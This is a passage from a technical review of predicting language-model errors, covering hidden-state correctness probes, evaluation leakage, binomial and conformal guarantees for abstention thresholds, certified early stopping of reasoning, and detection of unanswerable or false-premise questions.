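Nine of the twelve factual differences are statistically significant, so the models seem to have some privileged knowledge of facts. The advantage is close to zero in early layers and grows in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a fact. Ashuach and colleagues found no consistent advantage in mathematics in any layer. They conclude that the difficulty of a math problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

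On factual questions, a model's own probe has only a small advantage over another model's probe. The reported advantage of about 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other model's probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own, compared with about 0.75 for Gemma's own probe on the full test set. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging across layers raises the difference to 0.081.

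The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about its own model's success makes its predictions worse on these questions. The gap is evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information, but it doesn't measure how much an operator would gain from using them. An operator can't identify the disagreements in advance, and on the full test sets most models gained nothing.

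Much of the probes' signal reflects familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses...", and trained new probes on the model's hidden states. The new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' margin over chance on factual questions and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, they did no better than chance.

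### Two attempts at the same question

All of these probes use only the question. If a probe also uses the model's attempt at an answer, researchers can compare its scores for a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The question's difficulty is the same for both, so any difference in score must come from the attempts.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times per token. Each question lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained a linear probe on the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin tested the probe only on answers that had not stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

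On the first 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, based on the probabilities of those 48 tokens, reached only 0.515. But proof depth (the number of rules the model has to apply) and prompt length gave 0.686 without any information from inside the model.

Kirin then tested 1,164 harder questions using a stronger baseline that combined token confidence with six question features, including proof depth and which option was correct. An operator wouldn't know the correct option, but the baseline included it because the hidden states contained information about it. The last column shows how often each signal scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, over 73 pairs.

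| Signal | AUROC across questions | Right answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Probe | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both together | 0.734 | 69% |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to read the same text | 0.701 | 72% |
| Classifier using word and character frequencies | not given | 75% |

Across questions, the baseline does as well as the probe. Adding the probe to the baseline raises AUROC by 0.053, which could be due to chance. Within questions, the baseline is close to guessing while the probe is right about three times in four, so the probe detects more than difficulty. But two classifiers that read only the text do about as well as the probe, so much of this information is also in the text.

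The signal seems to partly reflect how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs from these questions, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest. Kirin repeated the comparison on school arithmetic problems and on a related model, where the probe favoured the right answer 53% and 57% of the time, respectively. Either result could be due to chance.

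For abstention, Kirin used a probe that reads all the reasoning up to the final-answer line. When the system used the probe to choose which 70% of the logic questions to answer, 92.6% of its answers were right, compared with 88.4% when it used surface features such as length and token confidence.

The early probe, which uses only 48 tokens, did not measurably improve on a baseline that included agreement among all four finished samples. It still carried some information not captured by agreement. Among answers that matched every other usable sample, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, although only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

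A signal that distinguishes between attempts at the same question may still track the model's own judgement of an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, took a right and a wrong answer to each question from the same model and asked the model to judge both. The important cases were wrong answers that the model confidently judged right and right answers that it confidently judged wrong.

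Lu computed the direction from the average hidden state of wrong answers to that of right answers. When Lu applied the direction from mathematics questions to film questions, or the reverse, it scored wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers the model had rejected 57% to 87% of the time. This suggests that a transferred probe may repeat the model's own misjudgements. However, the cases were specially selected, so the result doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use, and Lu didn't test probes fitted to the new task.

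### How a test can give away the answer

Kirin's study also documents several ways to make a probe look better than it is. Earlier versions of the study said the probe at the final-answer line made its prediction before the answer. When Kirin checked 1,557 answers, 56% already contained the correct conclusion in the text the probe read. This doesn't matter for an abstention rule that acts on finished answers, but it means the probe may be evaluating a conclusion already in the text rather than predicting whether the model will reach the right one.

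The arithmetic test had two further problems. Kirin had cut each solution at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so where the text ended depended on the correct answer, which also determined the label. Many labels were also wrong. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as right, but when the limit was raised to 448, 94.2% of the answers that could be scored were right. A probe trained on the original labels could therefore do well by detecting solutions that were about to reach the token limit.

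Splitting the data at random can also leak information, because answers to the same question may end up in both the training and test data. A probe can then score higher because it was trained on the same questions. Kirin found this error in an earlier paper and now keeps all the answers to a question on the same side of the split.

Baselines can also fail unnoticed. Kirin's combined probe compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a few surface features. In one test, the surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined score was effectively the hidden-state score. The later tests compress only the hidden states.

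Problems like these are common in published benchmarks. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that feeding models prewritten answers, instead of letting them write their own, inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used benchmarks. After controlling for this effect, it found that most established detectors were close to chance. Two probes trained on hidden states still reached 0.91 on one benchmark, but on a harder one every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

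### Reading the answer or working it out

A probe that predicts errors well on a clean test might still work by solving the problem itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, examined this possibility using sums such as 327 + 471. They trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the equals sign, using sums that the model got right about half the time. In the deepest layers, some probes identified the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy. Others identified the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time, even though the model was often wrong.

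Those probes might have read a correct result that the model failed to output, or they might have read the two numbers and learned to add them. To find out, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where probes could already read each digit of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding the numbers, they should have found the correct sum there too, but probes found it reliably only in much deeper layers.

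This makes it less likely that the probes were doing the addition themselves, but doesn't rule it out, because later layers may hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result. That would make them more useful than a probe that does its own arithmetic, which would work only on problems simple enough for a small classifier. Error detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the addition steps of word problems. The detector that Sun and colleagues used to prompt corrections flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of the flagged steps were wrong.

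### When difficulty is enough

If a system only has to decide whether to answer a question or pass it to a person, a difficulty score can work well. It may be the better choice, since a text classifier takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model's weights. But the classifier's scores become less reliable when the topics change, as they did on ParaRel.

A score based only on question difficulty is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't help choose between them. A system that kept sampling until the score passed its threshold would accept the first answer to an easy question, right or wrong, and would never accept an answer to a hard one.

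## Setting an abstention threshold with a statistical guarantee

Phillips and colleagues set the abstention threshold using a set of labelled questions, choosing the lowest threshold that kept the error rate among accepted answers within the target. A threshold chosen this way will often exceed the target error rate on new questions, because it met the target partly by luck on the labelled sample. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) calls this method the naive rule. The rule has no statistical guarantee, so missing the target doesn't contradict any theorem, but it does harm when people read the target as a guarantee.

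A statistical guarantee requires a calibration set of labelled questions that were not used to train the model or the score. The calibration questions and future questions must also be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Questions drawn independently from the same fixed distribution are exchangeable.

### Certifying one threshold

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold before seeing any labels. Of the calibration answers, m pass the threshold and k of those are wrong. The observed error rate is k/m, but the true rate could be higher. The exact binomial bound is the value b that solves

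Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate were b. With δ = 0.10, a true rate above b would produce a result this good less than 10% of the time, so the operator can put the selective risk at b or below with 90% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe this as the tightest possible bound in this setting.

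When there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence then requires 0.95ᵐ to be no more than 0.10. This first happens at m = 45, where it is 0.099. For a 1% bound, m has to be 230. Each error raises the requirement:

| Wrong answers among those accepted | Accepted answers needed to certify 5% | Accepted answers needed to certify 1% |
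|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 105 | 531 |
| 3 | 132 | 667 |

Three errors in 132 answers is an observed error rate of 2.3%, less than half the rate the operator can certify. Only accepted answers count, so at 25% coverage the operator needs about 180 labelled questions to get 45 accepted answers.

In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.90 to 170 examination answers and 23 vignette answers, all of them correct. If the 0.90 threshold was fixed in advance and the questions were a random sample, the 90% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.3% for the examination and 9.5% for the vignettes, which is higher because it is based on fewer answers.

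### Trying many thresholds

Operators rarely know a good threshold in advance, and trying several on the same calibration set weakens the guarantee. If ten unsafe thresholds each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time. Real thresholds accept many of the same answers, which usually reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv choose the threshold by binary search. They sort the labelled examples by score and start in the middle. If the bound there meets the target, they try a lower threshold; otherwise, they try a higher one. With 1,000 examples, the search tests ten thresholds, so they divide δ by ten. An overall confidence of 90% then requires 99% confidence at each threshold, which doubles the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% bound from 45 to 90.

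They tested the method on image classifiers with a 99.9% confidence level for the guarantee. A network with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, answered 78.6% of the test images when the target error rate was 1%, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96.0% of the images and got 4.86% of those wrong.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that the search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target, because selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold increases. The proof also has a gap, because it applies the bound to each threshold as if it were fixed in advance, although the search chooses each one after seeing the labels at the previous ones. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds visited may therefore not be enough.

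*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the error rate exceeds the target α. The p-value is the binomial probability of at most k errors in m answers when the error rate is α. A small p-value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the error rate exceeded α.

The Bonferroni correction is one way to combine the tests. It certifies a threshold only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds. With the grid of 1,001 thresholds that Angelopoulos and colleagues used for image classification, certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence would require at least 180 accepted answers, even if none were wrong.

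Fixed-sequence testing usually needs far fewer. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, normally from strict to lenient, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. In this invented example there are 400 calibration questions, a 5% target and δ = 0.10:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0.046 | certified |
| 0.90 | 100 | 1 | 0.037 | certified |
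| 0.85 | 140 | 3 | 0.077 | certified |
| 0.80 | 180 | 6 | 0.200 | fails, testing stops |
| 0.75 | 230 | 6 | 0.056 | not tested |

The operator uses 0.85, which gives 35% coverage. The threshold of 0.75 would have passed if tested alone, but testing had already stopped. With a Bonferroni correction for five thresholds, a threshold would need a p-value of at most 0.02 to pass, and none of the five has one that low.

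Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests because it stops at the first threshold that fails. To certify any unsafe threshold, it would have to pass the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of this is at most δ. The order must not depend on the calibration labels. In this example, the sequence should also start with a threshold that accepts at least 45 answers, because one that accepts fewer can't pass and would end the testing immediately.

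After testing, the operator may choose any certified threshold for any reason, such as cost, without weakening the guarantee. But comparing several signals on the same calibration set requires a correction, because each signal has its own sequence of tests. Splitting δ equally between the signals is enough.

### From prediction sets to conformal risk control

Conformal prediction assumes only that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. In its basic form, it returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. Each calibration question gets a score for how poorly its right answer fits the model, such as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. The cutoff is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores, which is the 95th smallest when n = 99 and α = 5%. The score of the new question's right answer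 is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores, so it falls at or below the cutoff with probability at least 1 − α. On a multiple-choice question, the set contains every option whose score is at or below the cutoff.

Free-text answers have no such list of options, and a deployed system usually has to give one answer or none. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a loss of 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. If Lₙ(t) is the average loss over n calibration questions at threshold t, the rule picks the lowest t for which

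n/(n + 1) × Lₙ(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α. Since n × Lₙ(t) is the number k of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 199 calibration questions and α = 5%, k can be at most 9.

The extra 1 counts the new question as an error. If the operator knew the labels of all n + 1 questions, a threshold at which the model answers at most 5% of them incorrectly would be enough, because the new question is equally likely to be any of them. Counting the new question as an error gives a threshold at least as strict as that one.

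If the model makes no errors on the calibration questions, 19 of them are enough for a 5% target. This is far fewer than a binomial bound needs, but the guarantee is weaker. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new question. The threshold can therefore be too lenient for some calibration sets, as long as stricter thresholds for others keep the average risk within the target. An operator has only one calibration set, and a 5% average guarantee implies only that its risk stays below 50% with 90% confidence.

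Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested versions of the guarantee that hold with a chosen confidence, which generally need a larger safety margin. With 1,000 questions, Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest such bound, adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed loss at 95% confidence, while conformal risk control adds about 0.1.

### Two meanings of a 5% error rate

Conformal risk control, as used here, limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The binomial bound limits the selective risk, which is the share of the system's answers that are wrong. Selective risk equals the share of all questions answered wrongly divided by coverage.

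If a system answers 25% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, then 20% of its answers are wrong. At 80% coverage, the same 5% means that 6.25% of its answers are wrong. An operator who wants at most 5% of answers to be wrong at 25% coverage has to set the target for wrong answers as a share of all questions at 1.25%.

Conformal risk control uses the error rate over all questions because abstaining can never raise that rate. Abstaining can make selective risk rise or fall, as it did in the ten-answer example near the start. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that accepting one more right answer lowers selective risk and accepting one more wrong answer raises it.

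A method called LEC avoids the problem by rewriting the target as a condition on an average. Let A be 1 if the system answers and W be 1 if the answer is wrong; otherwise each is 0. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of A × (W − α) is zero or less. With α = 5%, each wrong answer adds 0.95 to the total and each right one subtracts 0.05, so 19 right answers offset one wrong one.

| Method | What it limits | How the guarantee holds |
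|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound, one fixed threshold | Errors among given answers | With a chosen confidence |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's search | Errors among given answers | With a chosen confidence, subject to the gap in the proof |
| Learn then Test | Either rate, depending on the loss | With a chosen confidence |
| Conformal risk control with the "answered and wrong" loss | Wrong answers over all questions | On average over calibration sets |
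| LEC | Errors among given answers | On average over calibration sets |

Prediction sets can also serve as an abstention rule if the system answers only when the set contains a single option. A single option is wrong only when the set has missed the right answer, which happens for at most 5% of all questions when α is 5%. Because that total includes questions the system declines to answer, more than 5% of the answers it gives may be wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some other methods instead limit the expected share of errors in a selected batch. An operator comparing two systems with 5% guarantees should therefore check which error rate the 5% limits in each.

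### A poor signal costs coverage

None of these methods requires a good score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that risk control holds regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that also works with any uncertainty score and bounds the error among the answers the model gives, at a chosen confidence level.

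Under exchangeability, a poor signal lowers coverage but leaves the guarantee valid. If a model is wrong 40% of the time and its score carries no information, about 40% of the accepted answers are wrong at every threshold. With a target error rate of 5%, the tests almost always fail and the system abstains on everything. A somewhat better score might pass at 10% coverage, and an excellent one at 55%.

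The probabilities don't have to be calibrated either, because a procedure that works through the answers in order of score depends only on their ranking.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who introduced conformal abstention for language models, illustrate this drawback in experiments with Gemini Pro. Their main signal was agreement between samples. The model gives one answer, then ten more with some randomness, and judges how many of the ten match the first. They compared this count with a version weighted by the model's probabilities, and with the log-probability of the first answer. One test used puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day. The table below shows the results of conformal risk control on this test with a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions. The last column is the average error rate divided by the average coverage.

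| Signal | Answered and wrong | Abstained | Errors among given answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matching samples | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Expected number of matches | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

All three signals met the target, but the system had to abstain about twice as often with log-probability. With that signal, more than 10% of the given answers were wrong, which the guarantee allows. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, log-probability did about as well as the other two. Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, and certification doesn't fix this. If such answers are common, the threshold has to rise, and if they share the top score with right answers, there may be no threshold that passes.

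The guarantee also depends on correct labels. For the puzzles, the language model itself judged whether an answer matched the reference. In a manual check of 100 answers, four that it had marked as right were wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, so a measured 8% could be 13%.

Some of their results for the versions with a chosen confidence level also look wrong. With ten calibration questions, one version had an average loss of 12.3% against a target of 10%. Certifying a loss of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 questions, even if the model answers them all correctly, so a valid procedure would have abstained every time.

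### What the average hides

All of these guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over the questions the system will face, but not for each question or group of questions. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are about common diseases and 2% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are about rare diseases and 32% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so the system meets a 5% target even though almost a third of its answers about rare diseases are wrong.

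A 5% bound also doesn't mean that each accepted answer is 95% likely to be right. Answers just above the threshold are usually more likely to be wrong than those with the highest scores. In the fixed-sequence example, one of the 100 answers scoring at least 0.90 was wrong, compared with two of the 40 scoring between 0.85 and 0.90.

Methods such as the one in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) are designed to control the risk within groups. The simplest approach certifies a threshold for each group separately, which takes many more labels. For ten groups, a 5% bound that holds for all of them at once with 90% confidence requires 90 accepted answers per group with no errors, or 900 in total. The operator also has to define the groups beforehand, and the risk is not controlled within any group they leave out.

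Confidence is also an average, so if an operator certifies 50 independent systems at 90% confidence, up to five of them can be expected to exceed their target, and the calibration data don't identify which. The guarantee applies only to the model that produced the calibration answers. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists a fixed model among the assumptions, so retraining the model requires a new calibration, as does a change in the questions.

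### Scoring what the MLPs add

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine an internal signal with a guarantee on the answers given. They argue that the accuracy of those answers is the useful quantity, because operators can already see how often a system answers.

Their signal comes from the MLPs, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge. For each token and layer, they measure how much the MLP contributes to the hidden state, how far its update turns that vector, and how closely the result aligns with the typical direction for right answers or for wrong ones. Turning matters because the ranking of next tokens depends only on the final vector's direction, so rotating it can put a different token first. They then compute how far these measurements lie from those of right and wrong answers, and train a classifier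 to combine the distances with the token's output probability.

On Gemma 3 4B, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 across six question sets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the output probabilities alone. The improvement was large on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (0.86 against 0.60), and negligible on commonsense questions (0.72 against 0.71). The comparison gives the combined score an advantage, because it learned from labelled answers and the baselines in the main results did not. Xu and colleagues used 80% of their labelled data to build the signal and 10% to calibrate the threshold.

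In their procedure the operator chooses the coverage q and receives a lower bound on accuracy:

P(right | answered) ≥ r / (q + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of right answers among the n calibration questions, and r is a lower bound on the share of those right answers that the system accepts. Suppose the model gets 120 of 200 calibration questions right, the operator chooses 50% coverage, and 84 of the 101 accepted answers are right. Then r is 84/121, or 69.4%, and the bound is 0.694/0.505 × 0.60 = 82.5%. The accepted answers have an observed accuracy of 83.2%, so the safety margin is less than one point.

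The margin is this thin because the formula treats accuracy on the calibration set, c/n, as the model's true accuracy, which exchangeability doesn't justify. A model with a true accuracy of 55% would get at least 120 of 200 questions right about 9% of the time, and using 55% in the formula lowers the bound to 75.6%. An exact binomial bound on the 101 accepted answers puts their accuracy at about 77% or higher with 90% confidence. In a test on simple factual questions, accuracy stayed above the published bound across a wide range of thresholds, so the formula may work well in practice, but it is not a strict guarantee.

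Across the six question sets, an average of only 75.0% of the answers given were right, though this was the best result of all the scores compared.

### Certifying when a model may stop reasoning

The same tests can certify other decisions, such as when a reasoning model may stop. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) averages the last-layer hidden states over each reasoning step and applies a linear probe. It sets the probe's stopping threshold with Learn then Test and fixed-sequence testing. Trained on 500 difficult mathematics and science questions and calibrated on 450, the method cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy, but this was measured on only 50 test questions. On three other benchmarks, it saved at most 20%.

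One probe predicted whether the model would be right if it stopped reasoning now, and it was overconfident. Some questions are too hard for the model however long it reasons, so even full reasoning may not meet a target error rate. Another probe predicted whether the current answer would match the one after full reasoning, and it stayed closer to its stated error rates. Letting the model finish reasoning always meets this second target, because the final answer matches itself. But stopping early on a wrong answer also counts as a success if full reasoning would give the same answer, so the guarantee does not cover correctness.

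The certificate also relates only indirectly to the stopping decision. Wu and colleagues define the loss as the gap between the probe's probability and the actual outcome, so the certificate bounds the probe's average error rather than the share of answers that stopping changes. This loss can take any value from 0 to 1, but the exact binomial test they use is meant for losses of exactly 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a looser bound for fractional losses.

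Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measure the harm of stopping early by counting lost questions, which full reasoning would have answered correctly but the early answer gets wrong. In one problem, two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the task is to find the older one's age in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and correctly answered 109. When interrupted, it answered 112 after 256 tokens and 109 after 512. A rule that stops at 256 tokens therefore loses this question, while one that stops at 512 gets it right and saves about half of the tokens.

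They certified, with 95% confidence, that each rule loses at most 5% of all questions. The simplest rule gives every question the same token budget. LearnStop, a learned rule, uses features of the provisional answers, such as their probability and whether they have stopped changing. HiddenStop uses a linear probe on the hidden state. The table shows the tokens saved with Qwen3-8B.

| Test questions | Fixed budget | LearnStop | HiddenStop |
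|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |

The probe was a weak signal, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, but HiddenStop lost only 2.2% and 3.3% of the questions, well within the limit. The weak probe reduced the savings, just as a weak abstention signal reduces coverage. Dong and colleagues tested one linear probe on one model, so a better probe might save more. Still, on MMLU-Pro HiddenStop did much worse than a fixed budget, which needs no training data.

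A limit on lost questions doesn't cap the total share of wrong answers, because questions that full reasoning gets wrong don't count as lost. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B answered about 37% incorrectly even with full reasoning. A rule that loses another 5% could be wrong on 42% of the questions and still meet its target.

The choice of test had a large effect on the savings. With the exact binomial test and fixed-sequence testing, LearnStop saved 22.7% of tokens on average over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Correcting for every threshold instead of testing in sequence reduced the savings to 13.8%, and replacing the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality reduced them to 0.9%. The signal and the calibration data were the same each time, so an operator who sees very low coverage should check the bound before concluding that the signal is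 weak.

Too few calibration questions had a similar effect. At 95% confidence, certifying a 5% limit requires at least 59 questions with none lost, or 72 if the operator divides δ between two kinds of rule. With 25 or 50 questions, Dong and colleagues could not certify any early stopping, so the system fell back on full reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, where they had 99 calibration questions, LearnStop saved 19.2% of tokens with Qwen3-32B when they tested it alone. When they divided δ to choose between LearnStop and a fixed budget, they could no longer certify a rule that lost even one calibration question, and the saving fell to 7.6%.

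## Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no right answer. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a Reddit forum, where someone asked how exactly power plants store current. Power plants don't store current, so any direct answer misleads. A good response corrects the premise, and if the system can't do that, it should abstain.

A system has two reasons to abstain: the model's answer may be wrong, or the question may have no proper answer. A question can be unanswerable because it omits a necessary fact, because nobody knows the answer, or because it rests on a false premise.

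Models often answer questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models available in late 2025 failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Models are especially likely to leave a premise unchallenged if they can use it to work out the answer. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), models flagged an unsupported premise in a word problem 8 to 30 percentage points less often when it supplied a number for the calculation, such as a price, than when it supplied an irrelevant fact, such as a birthplace.

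### Two signals for two kinds of error

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one signal can detect both kinds of error. The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Its unanswerable questions include one about what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050.

Wagner gave each of five models 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for one model). This produced three classes: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

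For each model, Wagner trained four logistic regressions. Two used output confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The other two used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. These are their AUROCs:

| Signal and target | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
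| Output confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Output confidence predicts whether an answer is correct much better than it predicts whether a question is answerable. Hidden states predict answerability almost perfectly, and in the three larger models they also predict correctness well.

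The average scores for Gemma show why a single threshold on either signal falls short. The units are standard deviations.

| Class | Output confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable questions | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Output confidence barely separates wrong answers from unanswerable questions, and the answerability score barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Training could have made the score similar for right and wrong answers, because both were labeled "answerable". Wagner therefore retrained the score without any wrong answers. The retrained score still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

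### How much the wording gives away

The near-perfect scores on SelfAware are largely due to how Yin and colleagues built the dataset. They took the unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and the answerable ones from existing question-answering datasets, so the two groups differ in style and vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words of the question had an AUROC of 0.87 in Wagner's test.

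In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.94 using the words alone. They then removed the part of each hidden state that word frequencies could predict. Probes on what remained still reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 in six newer models, so the hidden states contain information beyond vocabulary.

CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from one Reddit forum. Yu and colleagues had annotators use the most upvoted reply to decide whether each question rested on a false premise, and about 25% did. Wagner tested the same five models on 500 questions with false premises and 500 without.

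| Signal | AUROC for false premises |
|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden state, logistic regression | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference between class averages | 0.74–0.78 |

The models were about as confident on questions with false premises as on sound ones. Hidden states did better on the false-premise questions than any outside signal Wagner tried, but far worse than they did on SelfAware.

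Counting words is a weak baseline, however. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the question text alone, and it reached a macro-F1 of 66.9, compared with 70.9 for people who could search the web. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target cases flagged, and macro-F1 averages it over both classes. These figures aren't comparable with AUROC, but they suggest that the question text contains more useful information than a word count captures. Wagner did not compare the probe with a classifier trained on the question text.

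### A budget for each kind of error

Wagner's abstention rule uses both signals. The system answers only if

answerability score ≥ t₁ and answer confidence ≥ t₂

The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner trained the scores and chose the thresholds on one part of the data, certified them on a second part with exact binomial bounds, and measured coverage on a third. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

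The table gives the share of right answers that each rule kept. A tick marks each rule that met both budgets on the certification data.

| Rule | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence only | 12% ✓ | 38% | 27% ✓ | 31% ✓ | 41% |
| Answerability only | 50% | 12% | 55% ✓ | 44% ✓ | 35% ✓ |
| Both signals in one learned score | 88% ✓ | 75% | 73% | 81% ✓ | 47% |
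| Two thresholds | 62% | 75% | 100% | 75% ✓ | 47% ✓ |

With Llama, the test set contained only 16 right answers. Two thresholds kept 12 of them (75%), while a threshold on confidence alone kept 5 (31%). The learned score kept 13 (81%), but it doesn't show which kind of error caused an abstention. According to Wagner's abstract, two thresholds were the only rule to certify for the 14B model, but in the detailed results answerability alone also certified, with lower coverage.

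The two-threshold rule met the budget for unanswerable questions with every model except Qwen 3B, which answered one of 28, giving an upper bound of 16% on the rate of answering such questions. With Gemma and Qwen 7B, the rule did not meet the budget for wrong answers. No limit of 30% or less on wrong answers could be certified for any model, partly because each certification set contained only 18 to 23 wrong answers.

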